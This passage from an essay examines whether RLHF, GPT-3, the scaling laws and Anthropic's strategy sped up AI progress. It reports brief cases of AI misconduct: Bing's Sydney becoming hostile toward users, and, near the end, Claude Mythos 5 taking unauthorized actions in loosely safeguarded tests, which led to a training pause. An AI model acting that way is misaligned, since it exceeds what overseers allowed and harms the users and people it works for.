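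In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Users soon found that it could become hostile or declare its love for them, and that it sometimes used its internal codename, Sydney. Fortune (2023) described a "dark, creepy turn" in the chatbot's conversation with the journalist Kevin Roose, who admitted trying to push it out of its comfort zone. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said that the further a user led the chatbot in that direction, the further it got from reality. Microsoft soon limited conversations to five turns.

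Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, suggested that Microsoft had skipped RLHF. As the programmer Simon Willison summarized the theory in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*, Microsoft had licensed an advanced OpenAI model that had not yet received the training that went into ChatGPT, and had rushed it out to beat Google. Habryka took this as evidence for his side. If Branwen was right, he wrote, RLHF could make a product commercially viable when supervised training on chat transcripts could not.

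Outsiders can only infer how Microsoft trained Sydney. Sarah Bird, who led its responsible-AI engineering, described fine-tuning, filters and tests with simulated hostile users, but did not mention reinforcement learning. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about releasing a version of GPT-4 that needed more training. But *The New Yorker* reported that Microsoft had used RLHF with hundreds of workers, though this may have happened after the launch.

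Microsoft later confirmed that Sydney ran on an early version of GPT-4, so it probably had a better base model than ChatGPT, yet it behaved worse. This counts against the idea that a strong base model and a chat window were enough for ChatGPT's success. But it is only weak evidence that good supervised training would not have been enough, because Microsoft's seems to have been poor. One commenter pointed out that Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 did not, even though it had no reinforcement learning.

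Sydney also had problems that ChatGPT did not. It could search the web, where it found articles and posts about its own strange behavior. Mikhail Parakhin, who managed the project, said that in long conversations the model became confused about who had said what and began to continue the user's side of an argument. He also said that a year of trials had produced no complaints of this kind. But a press report on Bing's development, *Microsoft: This is how we integrated ChatGPT-style tech into Bing search*, noted that users in India had called Sydney rude in November 2022.

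Habryka predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix the Bing chatbot. In March, Parakhin said that Bing's new conversation modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". This fits the prediction, although Microsoft may have used some RLHF from the beginning.

### Typical answers and the worst answers

Suppose two chatbots give equally good answers on average, but one says something appalling in one conversation in 1,000 and the other in one in 100,000. With a million conversations a day, the first does so 1,000 times and the second ten times. That difference matters to the company because of the legal risk, but people who compare a few hundred pairs of answers will probably not see it.

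Ouyang and colleagues ran into this limit when they asked contractors to flag several kinds of bad answer, including sexual or violent content and insults to protected groups. Most were too rare to show a statistically significant difference between models, so we can infer little from their 73% about the risk of a scandal.

There are reasons to expect RLHF to help more with rare failures than with typical answers. Supervised fine-tuning shows a model good answers to copy, while comparisons also teach it which answers to avoid. Branwen added that a model trained by imitation can drift into a conversation unlike any of its examples, which then can't show it how to recover. In reinforcement learning, the model practices on its own answers, including its mistakes, and gets a low reward for the bad ones.

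But RLHF makes harmful answers rarer only if developers reward that. During InstructGPT's training, OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness first, and the model usually followed instructions even when they could lead to harm. When asked to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. The supervised model was the least toxic, but raters liked it least in that test. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it was giving very short or broken answers.

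### Later tests of supervised training

In May 2023, Zhou, Liu and colleagues published results in *LIMA* that strongly supported Christiano's prediction. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, people rated its answers as good as or better than those of text-davinci-003 in 65% of cases, and those of GPT-4, a much stronger model trained with RLHF, in 43%. Adding 30 example dialogues to the training data markedly improved its conversation.

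LIMA did less well on safety and reliability, which matter most in a public chatbot. When its developers tried 30 sensitive prompts, it answered only 80% of them safely. They also warned that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer, and that LIMA was less robust than commercial products. So a thousand good examples could produce an impressive chatbot in 2023, but probably not one a large company would have wanted to release to everyone.

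Meta could have relied on the simpler method of training on human-written examples, but decided against it. For *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron, Martin and colleagues stopped after collecting 27,540 examples because the model's answers were often as good as the ones people wrote. They spent most of their remaining effort on having people compare the model's answers, and gathered more than a million comparisons. In the first rounds, the model produced several answers, a reward model picked the best, and the developers trained the model to imitate it, without using reinforcement learning.

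*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar idea by keeping the reward model but replacing reinforcement learning with supervised training on the outputs the reward model scored highly. GPT-4 rated the results about as good as those from reinforcement learning.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removed the separate reward model as well. Rafailov and colleagues started from the usual goal of RLHF, to earn a high reward without moving too far from the original model, and showed mathematically that the best possible model for this goal already implies a reward. Apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward for answer A is

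r(A) = β × log(p(A) / p₀(A))

where p(A) is the probability that the trained model gives to the answer, p₀(A) is the original model's probability, and β sets the penalty for changing the model. When two answers share a prompt, the extra term cancels out. Developers can therefore put this reward into the formula that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 to predict people's choices, and train the language model directly until the predictions fit.

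For example, if β is 0.5 and training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the difference in reward is 0.5 × log(4), or about 0.69, and the formula gives a 67% probability that a person will prefer A. In a test on summaries, this method beat human-written summaries in 61% of comparisons, slightly more than the 57% for ordinary RLHF.

Christiano's prediction seems right about reinforcement learning, because these results show that developers could often replace it. They don't show that developers could do without human comparisons, because all of these methods except LIMA used them in some form. Direct preference optimization is also a poor guide to what would have happened without RLHF, because its inventors derived it from RLHF.

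Whether others would soon have developed RLHF is a separate question. Habryka pointed out that before ChatGPT, no other company focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, whose staff had come from OpenAI. DeepMind published a chatbot trained with RLHF, Sparrow, in September 2022, but Geoffrey Irving was one of its developers, so it is not an independent case either. Christiano answered that John Schulman wanted to make useful products and would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Meta's adoption of RLHF doesn't settle the question, because Meta could learn from OpenAI's papers.

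### Reinforcement learning on answers that a computer can check

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer, so developers do not need a reward model trained on people's choices. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) showed how much a model could gain this way. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a base model many problems, had it try each one several times and scored the attempts with a program. Training made attempts that scored above the average for that problem more likely. If one attempt in four was correct, the average score was 0.25, so training reinforced the correct attempt and discouraged the other three.

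The first version, R1-Zero, learned without human examples or preferences at this stage of training. Its success rate on a single attempt at the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71%.

This method draws partly on RLHF. DeepSeek used a simplified version of PPO, the algorithm Schulman had developed and OpenAI had used for InstructGPT, and kept the penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model. Because of RLHF, AI companies also had several years of practice at reinforcement learning on large language models and the software to do it.

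But the central idea does not depend on human feedback. Schulman and colleagues had tested PPO on games and simulated robots. In 2015, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train text generators on automatic scores for translations and summaries. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues used supervised training instead. They had a model write out its reasoning, then trained it on the attempts that reached the right answer. Given these precedents and the obvious value of better mathematics and code, someone would very likely have developed the method without RLHF, though perhaps later.

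DeepSeek still used human preferences in training. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so for the finished R1, DeepSeek added written examples and a final round of training that used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Its successor *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) combined reasoning, tasks for AI agents and human preferences in one stage of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used more than 10% as much compute for training after the base model as for the base model, compared with 1.6% for InstructGPT's RLHF.

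Part of Christiano's defense was that RLHF sped up AI only indirectly. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers directly improves models' skill at mathematics and programming. If experience with RLHF led researchers to develop that method sooner, Christiano's work also sped up AI in a way unrelated to ChatGPT's popularity.

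## What do the people behind GPT-3 and the scaling laws say about their part?

Christiano thought there was a stronger argument that safety-minded people did harm by helping to train language models than by developing RLHF. Many of the people behind OpenAI's language models, including Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown and Jack Clark, later founded Anthropic.

Dario Amodei and Clark have discussed this work at length, and both say they saw early how far scaling could go. Clark has written that GPT-2 helped set off the AI boom. Amodei has been vaguer about whether he sped AI up, and has called the creation of powerful AI "probably inevitable". Neither says in these accounts that building GPT-2 or GPT-3 was a mistake.

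### Why they made the models bigger

In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation Anthropic recorded in 2023 or later, the founders gave three safety reasons for working on ever larger language models. One was that a language model has to learn much of what people know but rarely say. At the time, some people expected AI to become very powerful without understanding human values, or even being able to communicate with us. The founders hoped that building AI on language would prevent this.

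Dario Amodei gave the second reason, RLHF, which he said was "the whole reason for scaling these models up" because the existing models weren't smart enough for it. Another founder, apparently Chris Olah, added a third reason, saying that Amodei's safety team at OpenAI had done the scaling research partly to forecast AI progress, so that people would take the team and its concerns seriously. Amodei replied, "Correct," so even by his own account RLHF was not the whole reason.

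There is good evidence that safety research was one reason OpenAI built larger language models. Christiano and Alec Radford tried using human feedback on a language model in 2017, with disappointing results, and OpenAI tried again with GPT-2 within months of announcing it. In 2019, before ChatGPT made this explanation useful, Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a language model people could give feedback to, strong enough for a real conversation about human values.

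But Christiano, who worked with Amodei, flatly denied that GPT began as an alignment strategy. Both men could be right, since Radford built the first GPT and Amodei's safety team may then have had its own reasons for wanting a bigger one.

RLHF is a weaker explanation for building GPT-3 than for building GPT-2, because basic human feedback did not need a model that large. By September 2020, it was already working well for summaries on a model less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3. But Amodei could not have known this when he planned GPT-3, and more ambitious methods such as debate did turn out to need far more capable models.

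The forecasting argument has a different problem. A forecast that leads a government to prepare for powerful AI can also lead an investor to fund it or a rival to start building it.

### The "Big Blob of Compute"

Amodei says he believed in scaling before language models gave him much evidence for it. In February 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, about a document he wrote in 2017 called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He argued in it that clever new techniques matter little compared with a few basic ingredients. He thought he had listed seven, of which these were the first five:

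1. the amount of computing power
2. the amount of data
3. the quality and variety of the data
4. the length of training
5. a training goal that keeps working as the system grows, such as predicting the next word or winning a game

The last two were technical measures to keep the calculations stable during training. The document was not specifically about language. OpenAI was also scaling up a system that played the video game Dota 2, and DeepMind had done the same with the board game Go.

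Amodei told Patel that RLHF was one example of the fifth ingredient. He seems to see RLHF and scaling as parts of the same recipe, which makes it harder to treat one as his safety work and the other as his capabilities work.

His dates don't quite fit. He told Patel that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote the document, but OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018. Either he wrote it a little later than he remembers, or he was thinking of when his colleagues were building the model. In both cases, the document predates GPT-2 and "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton made a similar argument.

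In a 2023 conversation with Midha, Amodei said GPT-2 had convinced him that scaling would work. His team gave the model five English sentences with French translations, then a sixth sentence in English, and it translated the sixth. The translation was terrible, almost worse than looking up each word in a dictionary, but the model had picked up the pattern. Amodei said his group concluded that predicting the next word was such a rich task that scaling "just absolutely has to work".

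He was surprised that GPT-3 could write simple Python programs. Python code made up only about 0.1 to 1% of the training data, and nobody had made a special effort to collect it. He reasoned that the skill was bound to improve with more code and a bigger model.

He remembered more doubt when he talked to Patel. When he first saw the scaling results in 2019, he said, it was "a 50/50 thing", though he thought success was much more likely than other people did. The two memories are compatible if he was sure that bigger models would be better but unsure whether they would ever become powerful AI. Even the more cautious version matters for judging his decision, because someone who thinks a line of research has a 50% chance of leading to powerful AI, and that such AI could be very dangerous, already has a strong reason to ask whether to pursue it.

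### Clark's reassessment of GPT-2

In June 2024, Clark looked back at GPT-2 in an essay in his newsletter, *Import AI 375*. He called the essay part of "reckoning with my own role in all of this". He recalled that when he and his colleagues looked at GPT-2, they also saw all the larger models that could follow it. He described a progression from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and then, with more scaling and RLHF, to ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude.

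Clark wrote that because of "things like GPT-2", the world was in the middle of "a large-scale industrialization of the AI sector". He plainly admitted acceleration, but he did not estimate how large it was and treated GPT-2 as one cause among several.

Clark also thought the staged release had backfired, because breaking with the norm of publishing everything had provoked people into building and releasing similar models, such as Salesforce's CTRL, OpenGPT-2 and Grover. He suspected there would have been fewer copies if OpenAI had simply released GPT-2, because fewer people would have wanted to prove it wrong.

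This is plausible, but fewer copies would not necessarily have meant slower progress. If OpenAI had released the model at once, people would have had less need to copy it because they could have downloaded it. The main reason to think the copies sped up AI is that the people who made them learned how to train large language models, which they would not have learned by downloading one.

Clark was most critical of the team's predictions. He wrote that the misuses OpenAI had warned about all happened, but mostly much later and with much better systems. The team had not foreseen the most disruptive use, which was mass-producing low-grade text to make money online. He thought they had gone wrong by imagining what an "evil OpenAI" would do, when few groups had OpenAI's skills and money. Misuse became common only once anyone could use the technology through a simple interface. The team had also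 made untested claims. It compared machine-written news articles with real ones, but ran no experiment to support its warning about impersonation.

These regrets are about overconfidence, not about building GPT-2. Clark cited an estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, and reckoned that the same model would cost about $250 in 2024. Even if both figures were twice as high, he wrote, nobody could control a technology that had become more than a hundred times cheaper in five years.

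A 200-fold fall in five years means the price drops by a factor of about 2.9 each year. At that rate, a group with $1 million could afford to train a model that now costs $10 million after a little over two years. Clark's argument shows that nobody could have kept GPT-2 scarce for long, but a two-year delay at the frontier might still matter a great deal to people who want more time for safety research. Prices also fell partly because so many people were working on AI, and Clark himself believed that GPT-2 had helped to cause that.

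He came away warier of strict AI policies, such as requiring licenses to develop AI or halting development worldwide. He thought people who were certain of one future tended to overlook the drawbacks of giving governments new powers. He still supported government monitoring of AI, which he had also promoted in testimony to Congress. But he still worried about the technology, and in *Import AI 431* (October 2025) he wrote that something was happening inside AI systems that people could not fully explain or predict, and that this was "inherently very scary".

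### Publishing the scaling laws and selling GPT-3

If the founders measured scaling so that people would take AI seriously, they also had a reason to publish, since they could not persuade people with a secret forecast. But in the group conversation, they gave that aim as their reason for doing the research and did not explain why OpenAI told its competitors how to divide a compute budget between model size and data.

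Clark's view of GPT-2 suggests a possible defense of publishing, that secrecy provokes imitation, but this defense is weaker for the scaling laws. Outsiders could react against the GPT-2 decision because OpenAI had announced it was withholding the model. If OpenAI had quietly kept the scaling curves to itself, its rivals would not have known there was anything to copy.

Amodei has provided a better argument, perhaps unintentionally. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, in March 2025, he said his group had measured the trends when models cost only $1,000 or $10,000 to train, which he compared to an academic grant. Many other laboratories could have afforded the same experiments. They mostly lacked a reason to think the results would be worth having, which the paper provided.

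In their conversation, the founders mostly discuss the commercial release of GPT-3 in terms of practical safeguards. One of them remembered Daniela Amodei asking, after they had finished GPT-3, whether they had heard of "trust and safety", the work internet companies do to prevent misuse of their products. She had managed such teams at the payments company Stripe. She replied that this work was a useful step between safety research and everyday practice, and a way to build up skills before the stakes became much higher. Her colleagues remembered this as a new idea, which is striking because OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 over concerns about misuse a year earlier.

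Hao has reported that people at OpenAI complained about how Sam Altman, its chief executive, handled the release. Dario Amodei's own explanations for leaving are more general. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that his group did not feel OpenAI's leaders took the technology's importance seriously, and declined to go into detail. In Bloomberg's *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview from June, he said more bluntly that disagreements about safety would not have been enough to make him leave, and that the problem was dishonesty and a loss of trust. He didn't mention the sale of GPT-3 in either answer.

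GPT-3 affected the timing of the departures. One founder recalled that in 2020, with GPT-3 and the scaling laws, the founders could "see it in front of us" and felt they had to act together before it was too late. So some of the urgency that led them to start another AI company came from a model they had built themselves.

### Among the first to see something inevitable

Amodei has claimed early insight into scaling at least three times. In Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he said he and some colleagues were "among the first believers" in scaling. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that they were "among the first to recognize" it, and that he couldn't overemphasize "how unlikely it seemed at the time". In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that he and his co-founders were "among the first to document and track" the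 scaling laws.

Later in the same essay, Amodei argued that nobody could stop AI or even slow it much. He wrote that the formula for powerful AI was so simple that its creation was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". He added: "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast."

These claims are compatible, since people can be among the first to notice something that was going to happen anyway. But calling powerful AI inevitable means only that it would have arrived eventually, and the argument about acceleration is about when. If it would otherwise have come ten years later, the people who brought it forward made an enormous difference.

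The "nearly as fast" claim is more convincing for 2026 than for 2019. By 2026 several companies were building frontier models and knew that scaling worked. In 2019, according to Amodei, many people inside and outside OpenAI did not believe it would. The more unusual his group's insight was, the less likely it is that somebody else would soon have acted on it.

One founder made a similar point in the group conversation, as a lesson from the past decade. The founder said that an apparently wise consensus is often just people following one another, and that those who bet against it contribute a great deal even if they are right only half the time, because they are adding "so much that is not being added by anyone else". This amounts to claiming that the group made a counterfactual difference. If we accept that claim about its achievements, it is hard to also assume that others would have built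 the same models almost as quickly.

But some of Amodei's own recollections suggest that others were close behind. The experiments were cheap, Sutton had published much the same idea by 2019, and DeepMind was already scaling up its game-playing systems.

Amodei used the word "inevitable" to argue against attempts to stop AI in 2026, so it would be a stretch to read the passage as a defense of what he did at OpenAI, including GPT-3. He also sometimes talks as if individual decisions can affect the pace of AI. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed its first chatbot by about six months, partly because it wasn't sure it wanted to "kick off a race".

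### Whether to work on AI at all

In November 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which he proposed laws to limit how fast AI advances. He began by recounting that he had started as a biologist and joined AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the best way to speed up medical research. He soon saw that AI would also bring serious risks, and by 2016 he was working on them. With no simple solutions in sight, he felt more troubled by the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all".

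He was describing a doubt from years before GPT-3 existed, so this isn't remorse about GPT-3. He then goes straight to the ideas behind Anthropic, without mentioning GPT-2, GPT-3 or the scaling laws.

Amodei answered that the chance of disaster from AI depends on how people build it, though he wrote that some people imagine it as a roll of the dice with fixed odds. He thought the chance varied with the safeguards developers used, how carefully they trained and tested their models, and whether they were willing to hold one back. In his view, a careful developer could therefore make the world safer by taking part, both through its own models and by setting an example.

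He said this matters most in a world where a sizable number of groups can build powerful AI. If many groups are going to build it anyway, one more careful developer may lower the overall risk. But if only a few can, and others learn from each new success how to join them, whether to build it is still a pressing question. The first situation describes 2026 fairly well. Whether it describes 2019 is less clear, and GPT-3 may have helped bring it about.

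Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that there was perhaps a 10 or 20% chance that AI would go wrong. In the Bloomberg interview three years later, he put the chance of civilizational collapse at 10 to 25%, and said that Anthropic lowered that chance more than it raised it.

He made his clearest admission about acceleration when he discussed Anthropic's strategy. He wrote that the company has more influence on its competitors when it is in the lead, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The same reasoning seems to apply to OpenAI in 2020, when GPT-3 put it well ahead of everyone else, but he did not make that connection. He also wrote that Anthropic had surely made many mistakes in dealing with this tension, but did not say what they were.

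Amodei and Clark made all these statements in essays, talks and interviews, not under oath. They fall into four groups:

| | Dario Amodei | Jack Clark |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | He was among the first to believe in scaling and to document it | The GPT-2 team "discovered something important" |
| Acceleration | Being ahead speeds up the field (said of Anthropic) | GPT-2 helped to industrialize AI, and its staged release prompted copies |
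| Regret | Unspecified mistakes at Anthropic | Overconfident predictions, with too few experiments behind them |
| Justification | RLHF needed better models; careful developers can lower the risk | The technology was getting cheaper too fast for anyone to control |

### The other founders

In the group conversation, Kaplan said lightheartedly that he moved into AI because he had grown bored with physics and wanted to spend more time with his friends. Amodei had won him over by showing him one result after another. Later, Kaplan said more seriously that he helped start Anthropic because he had become convinced that AI's impact was growing very steeply, and wanted to build an institution with people he trusted to make AI go well.

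Another founder, recognizable as Brown from his background in start-ups, said he wanted to help with AI safety in 2016 but didn't think he was good enough at mathematics. Some people he asked for advice told him he would need to be an expert in decision theory, and others doubted that very powerful AI was coming at all. OpenAI told him he could contribute to safety as an engineer. He went on to help build GPT-3, so in his case an offer to work on safety led to some of the most important capabilities work of the period.

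The founders also compared themselves to the physicists who first discussed nuclear weapons. One pointed out that in 1939 Enrico Fermi resisted the idea of a bomb because it seemed far-fetched, while Leo Szilard and Edward Teller took it seriously because they were worried about it. The founder argued that dismissing a dangerous idea can look like scientific caution. In that exchange, the founders discussed who had been right about what was possible, but not whether the physicists should have built the bomb.

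The Anthropic founder who expressed doubt most openly had joined OpenAI because it was a nonprofit where they could focus on safety. They were reluctant to leave, unsure that another AI lab would be good for the world, and argued for a long time that the new organization should be a nonprofit that did only safety research. They eventually accepted that the mission required a company. Their doubt was about starting Anthropic, not about having worked on GPT-3.

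The transcript doesn't name its speakers, and none of the remarks about scaling or GPT-3 clearly comes from McCandlish or Mann. The host of a separate interview, *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann*, introduced Mann as one of the architects of GPT-3, but that is the host's description, not Mann's. In a friendly conversation published by their own company, founders are also unlikely to question the work that made their names, so we can't tell from the transcript whether any of them has second thoughts about GPT-3.

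## Do Anthropic's leaders think the company has sped up the race?

Anthropic's leaders think so to some extent. Dario Amodei wrote in November 2026 that being ahead speeds up the field, and Anthropic had just taken the lead. But he thinks the company makes AI less dangerous overall. He has also given a rough estimate of how much time he believes the world gained when Anthropic held back its first chatbot in 2022, but a similar estimate of the time lost is hard to find.

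### The chatbot Anthropic held back

*Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, describes how a new chatbot named Claude awed the company's staff in the summer of 2022. Anthropic had about 50 employees, and Amodei knew that releasing Claude could make the company rich and famous. He kept it for internal safety testing because he feared starting a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. About three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," Amodei told TIME of the decision to hold Claude back. "But it's not totally clear-cut."

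Anthropic has explained the decision in slightly different ways. In 2023 it said it had wanted to use Claude for safety research first, and that it began offering Claude to the public once the model was less far ahead of what others had released. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025 that the company was also unsure how safe such a new technology was. In 2026 he talked mainly about the risk of an arms race. The 2023 explanation already implied that Anthropic did not want to release a model far ahead of its competitors', so the company did not invent the worry about a race afterwards.

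Amodei said on the investor Nikhil Kamath's podcast in February 2026 that "probably the world gained a few months", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. That is close to the longest delay the decision could have achieved, because ChatGPT came out only about three months later. The estimate also assumes that a chatbot from a little-known start-up would have caused as much excitement as ChatGPT did. And it measures a delay to the race, not to the arrival of powerful AI.

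If one launch could have started the race, launches can matter a great deal, including Anthropic's own. Amodei seems to answer that this opportunity came only once. He called the held-back model a "one-time overhang", and said that Anthropic could release Claude once somebody else had set off the arms race. Claude went on sale in March 2023, as NDTV noted. A second chatbot plausibly added less to the race than the first, but we can't infer from that how much the later versions added, after Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI.

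### What Anthropic wrote in 2023

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published the same month Claude came out, Anthropic wrote that a major reason for its existence was to do safety research on frontier systems, because some dangers might appear only in models close to human level and some safety methods work only on large models. It acknowledged a difficult trade-off: it had to make "every effort" to keep safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave careful researchers working on outdated models.

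Anthropic divided its research into three types. Capabilities research makes models better at tasks in general, and the company said it usually kept this work private because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". "Alignment capabilities" research develops ways to make models more helpful, honest and harmless. Alignment science tests how well those methods work. Anthropic put RLHF in the second group and said it considered it genuine safety research even though it also makes money.

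This policy limited the publication of methods for building stronger models, which is one way of speeding up competitors. It did less to limit other ways. Even if the company publishes nothing, a successful product shows competitors what is possible and investors what they might earn. The first two types are also hard to separate, since a method that makes a model more helpful can also make it more valuable.

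A good example is Constitutional AI, a method in which Anthropic gives a model a list of written principles and uses AI feedback in place of much of the human feedback. Anthropic counted it as alignment work. But elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic cited it as a sign that AI was beginning to speed up AI research, because it reduced the company's dependence on human feedback. Three years later, Amodei gave AI's growing role in building AI as his first reason for wanting to slow down.

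By 2023, at least one reader was worried that OpenAI and Anthropic, supposedly the two companies most concerned about safety, were speeding up both hype and progress by racing each other. Replying to *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a copy of the statement on a discussion forum, the reader accepted that large models are expensive and that Anthropic needed to raise money, but was still "quite scared" by the result.

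### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind?

Some early supporters thought Anthropic had promised more than this. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of Anthropic's first investors, got the impression from talking to Amodei that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, described this in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 post about one of Anthropic's models.

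Gwern Branwen remembered something similar from a conversation with Amodei in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. As he understood it, Anthropic would invest heavily in scaling and build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research. But it would sell only its second-best models, and would wait for somebody else to raise the standard before catching up, so that it could stay relevant without adding to the race. Branwen thought the first two versions of Claude fit this policy, because both were weaker than GPT-4.

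In an early public interview, one of Anthropic's leaders said that the company shouldn't be "racing ahead" or trying to build much bigger models than other organizations, and that it should do its safety work on models reasonably close to the best available. This was the speaker's view of what the company should do, and it could be interpreted in many ways.

The disagreement became public in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and advertised it as setting new industry benchmarks. Perrigo wrote that it was by some measures the most capable AI system available to the public, ahead of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. People who thought Anthropic had made a promise felt misled by the release.

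Anthropic employees replied that the company had made no such promise. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, recalled that when he tried to understand its strategy before joining, he never got the impression that it would refuse to advance the state of the art. He thought it had a vaguer plan to think carefully about when to release models and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety research. Other employees told a critic that staying behind might have been "our de facto strategic priorities at the time" but was never an explicit policy.

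Some outsiders thought the promise had never been believable, because hardly any company with billions of dollars of investment could keep it. Others answered that it had seemed more realistic before ChatGPT, when much less money was at stake. Critics also pointed to a pitch to investors in which Anthropic reportedly predicted that the companies with the best models would soon be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". That prediction is hard to reconcile with a plan to stay in second place.

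No public document contains a firm commitment, and even Stein-Perlman, who was critical of Anthropic, agreed that it was "not a hard public commitment". But Moskovitz and Branwen, who are very different people, independently remembered much the same thing. Most likely, Amodei described a real intention in 2022 and let people take it for a commitment. Anthropic then changed course as the market grew, without clearly announcing it. We can't rule out that Amodei deliberately misled them, or that both men heard what they hoped to hear.

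For the question of acceleration, Anthropic's intention to stay behind the frontier matters almost as much as the promise to do so, because there is little point in staying behind unless leading makes other companies go faster. So in 2022 Anthropic's leaders probably believed that leading had this effect, as Amodei has since written.

### The pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a different kind of limit, its Responsible Scaling Policy. It pledged to hold back models above certain levels of capability until it had strong enough safety measures. Under this policy Anthropic could now lead its competitors as long as its safeguards were adequate. Hubinger welcomed the policy as more explicit than the earlier strategy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies.

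In early 2026, in the third version of the policy, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. One outside review, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described the new version as a plan that the company could change at any time, and wrote that "the central principle is trust". The reviewer thought the most important commitments were regular risk reports, a published safety roadmap, and a chance for senior executives, the board and an independent trust to veto big advances in capabilities.

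Some supporters of such policies hoped that once several companies had adopted a safety measure, governments would find it easier to require it. They had never relied on the policies as unbreakable promises, so the loss of the pledge is less serious from their point of view. But the pledge was the only part of the policy that obliged Anthropic to slow down even if nobody else did, and without it outsiders have less reason to expect Anthropic to slow down alone.

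The change fits Amodei's claim in January 2026 that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast. A company that believes this will expect a pause of its own to hurt it a great deal and slow AI very little.

### From binding tests to a petition

By 2024, Amodei had told Perrigo that he would ask governments for drastic action if making AI safe turned out to be nearly impossible. In that case, he would want Anthropic to collect "very strong evidence" and warn officials of a clear and present danger. He said such a warning would not have been credible at the time.

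In June 2026 Amodei thought there was now evidence of serious risk, but he did not yet ask for a slowdown. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed that governments treat frontier models like airplanes, with compulsory tests and the power to block unsafe models. He wrote that stronger measures might become necessary, perhaps fairly soon, but added, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves".

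Amodei's main evidence was Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had announced in April. It was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it had, in his words, "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". He presented this as proof of how powerful AI had become, and by his account the model did more than years of argument to make the risks undeniable. It was also an example of Anthropic reaching a dangerous ability first.

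A month later, Amodei signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition to the US government. Allwork.Space's *More than 1100 tech workers urge U.S. to back global effort* (2026) quotes the petition's main request, for an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". So the signers wanted governments to be able to slow AI down, but did not ask them to do it yet.

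Of the 1,134 people who had signed by July 28, 533 worked at Anthropic, more than at any other company. They included Clark, Kaplan and Mann, as well as John Schulman, who had helped develop RLHF at OpenAI. In an official statement of support, Anthropic said its own research on AI that improves itself showed the need for such tools, so that society could prepare. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reproduced the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

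The usual explanation for asking the government was that no company could slow down alone. Fortune (2026) reported experts' view that a company that tried to would risk losing ground to less careful competitors, and that only neutral, government-backed rules could hold everyone to the same standard and check compliance. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Amodei had made the same comparison two years earlier, when he talked to Perrigo about holding Claude back, and said he wanted to change the industry so that the dilemma disappeared.

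Signing the petition was not an admission that Anthropic had sped up AI, because someone can believe both that AI is moving too fast and that it would move just as fast without them. But the prisoner's dilemma is a poor excuse for the companies in it, because each company helps keep the others from stopping.

Soon after dropping the pledge, Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). The pause followed two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took actions that nobody had authorized. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that testers had deliberately run the models involved without their normal cybersecurity safeguards, and that in one case a badly configured test gave a model access to the internet. Anthropic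 was evidently still willing to pause without the pledge. But OpenAI had already announced a pause of its own, so this doesn't show what Anthropic would do if its main competitor kept going.

### The two essays on pacing

Amodei went further in September 2026, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models' capabilities. The first of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic.

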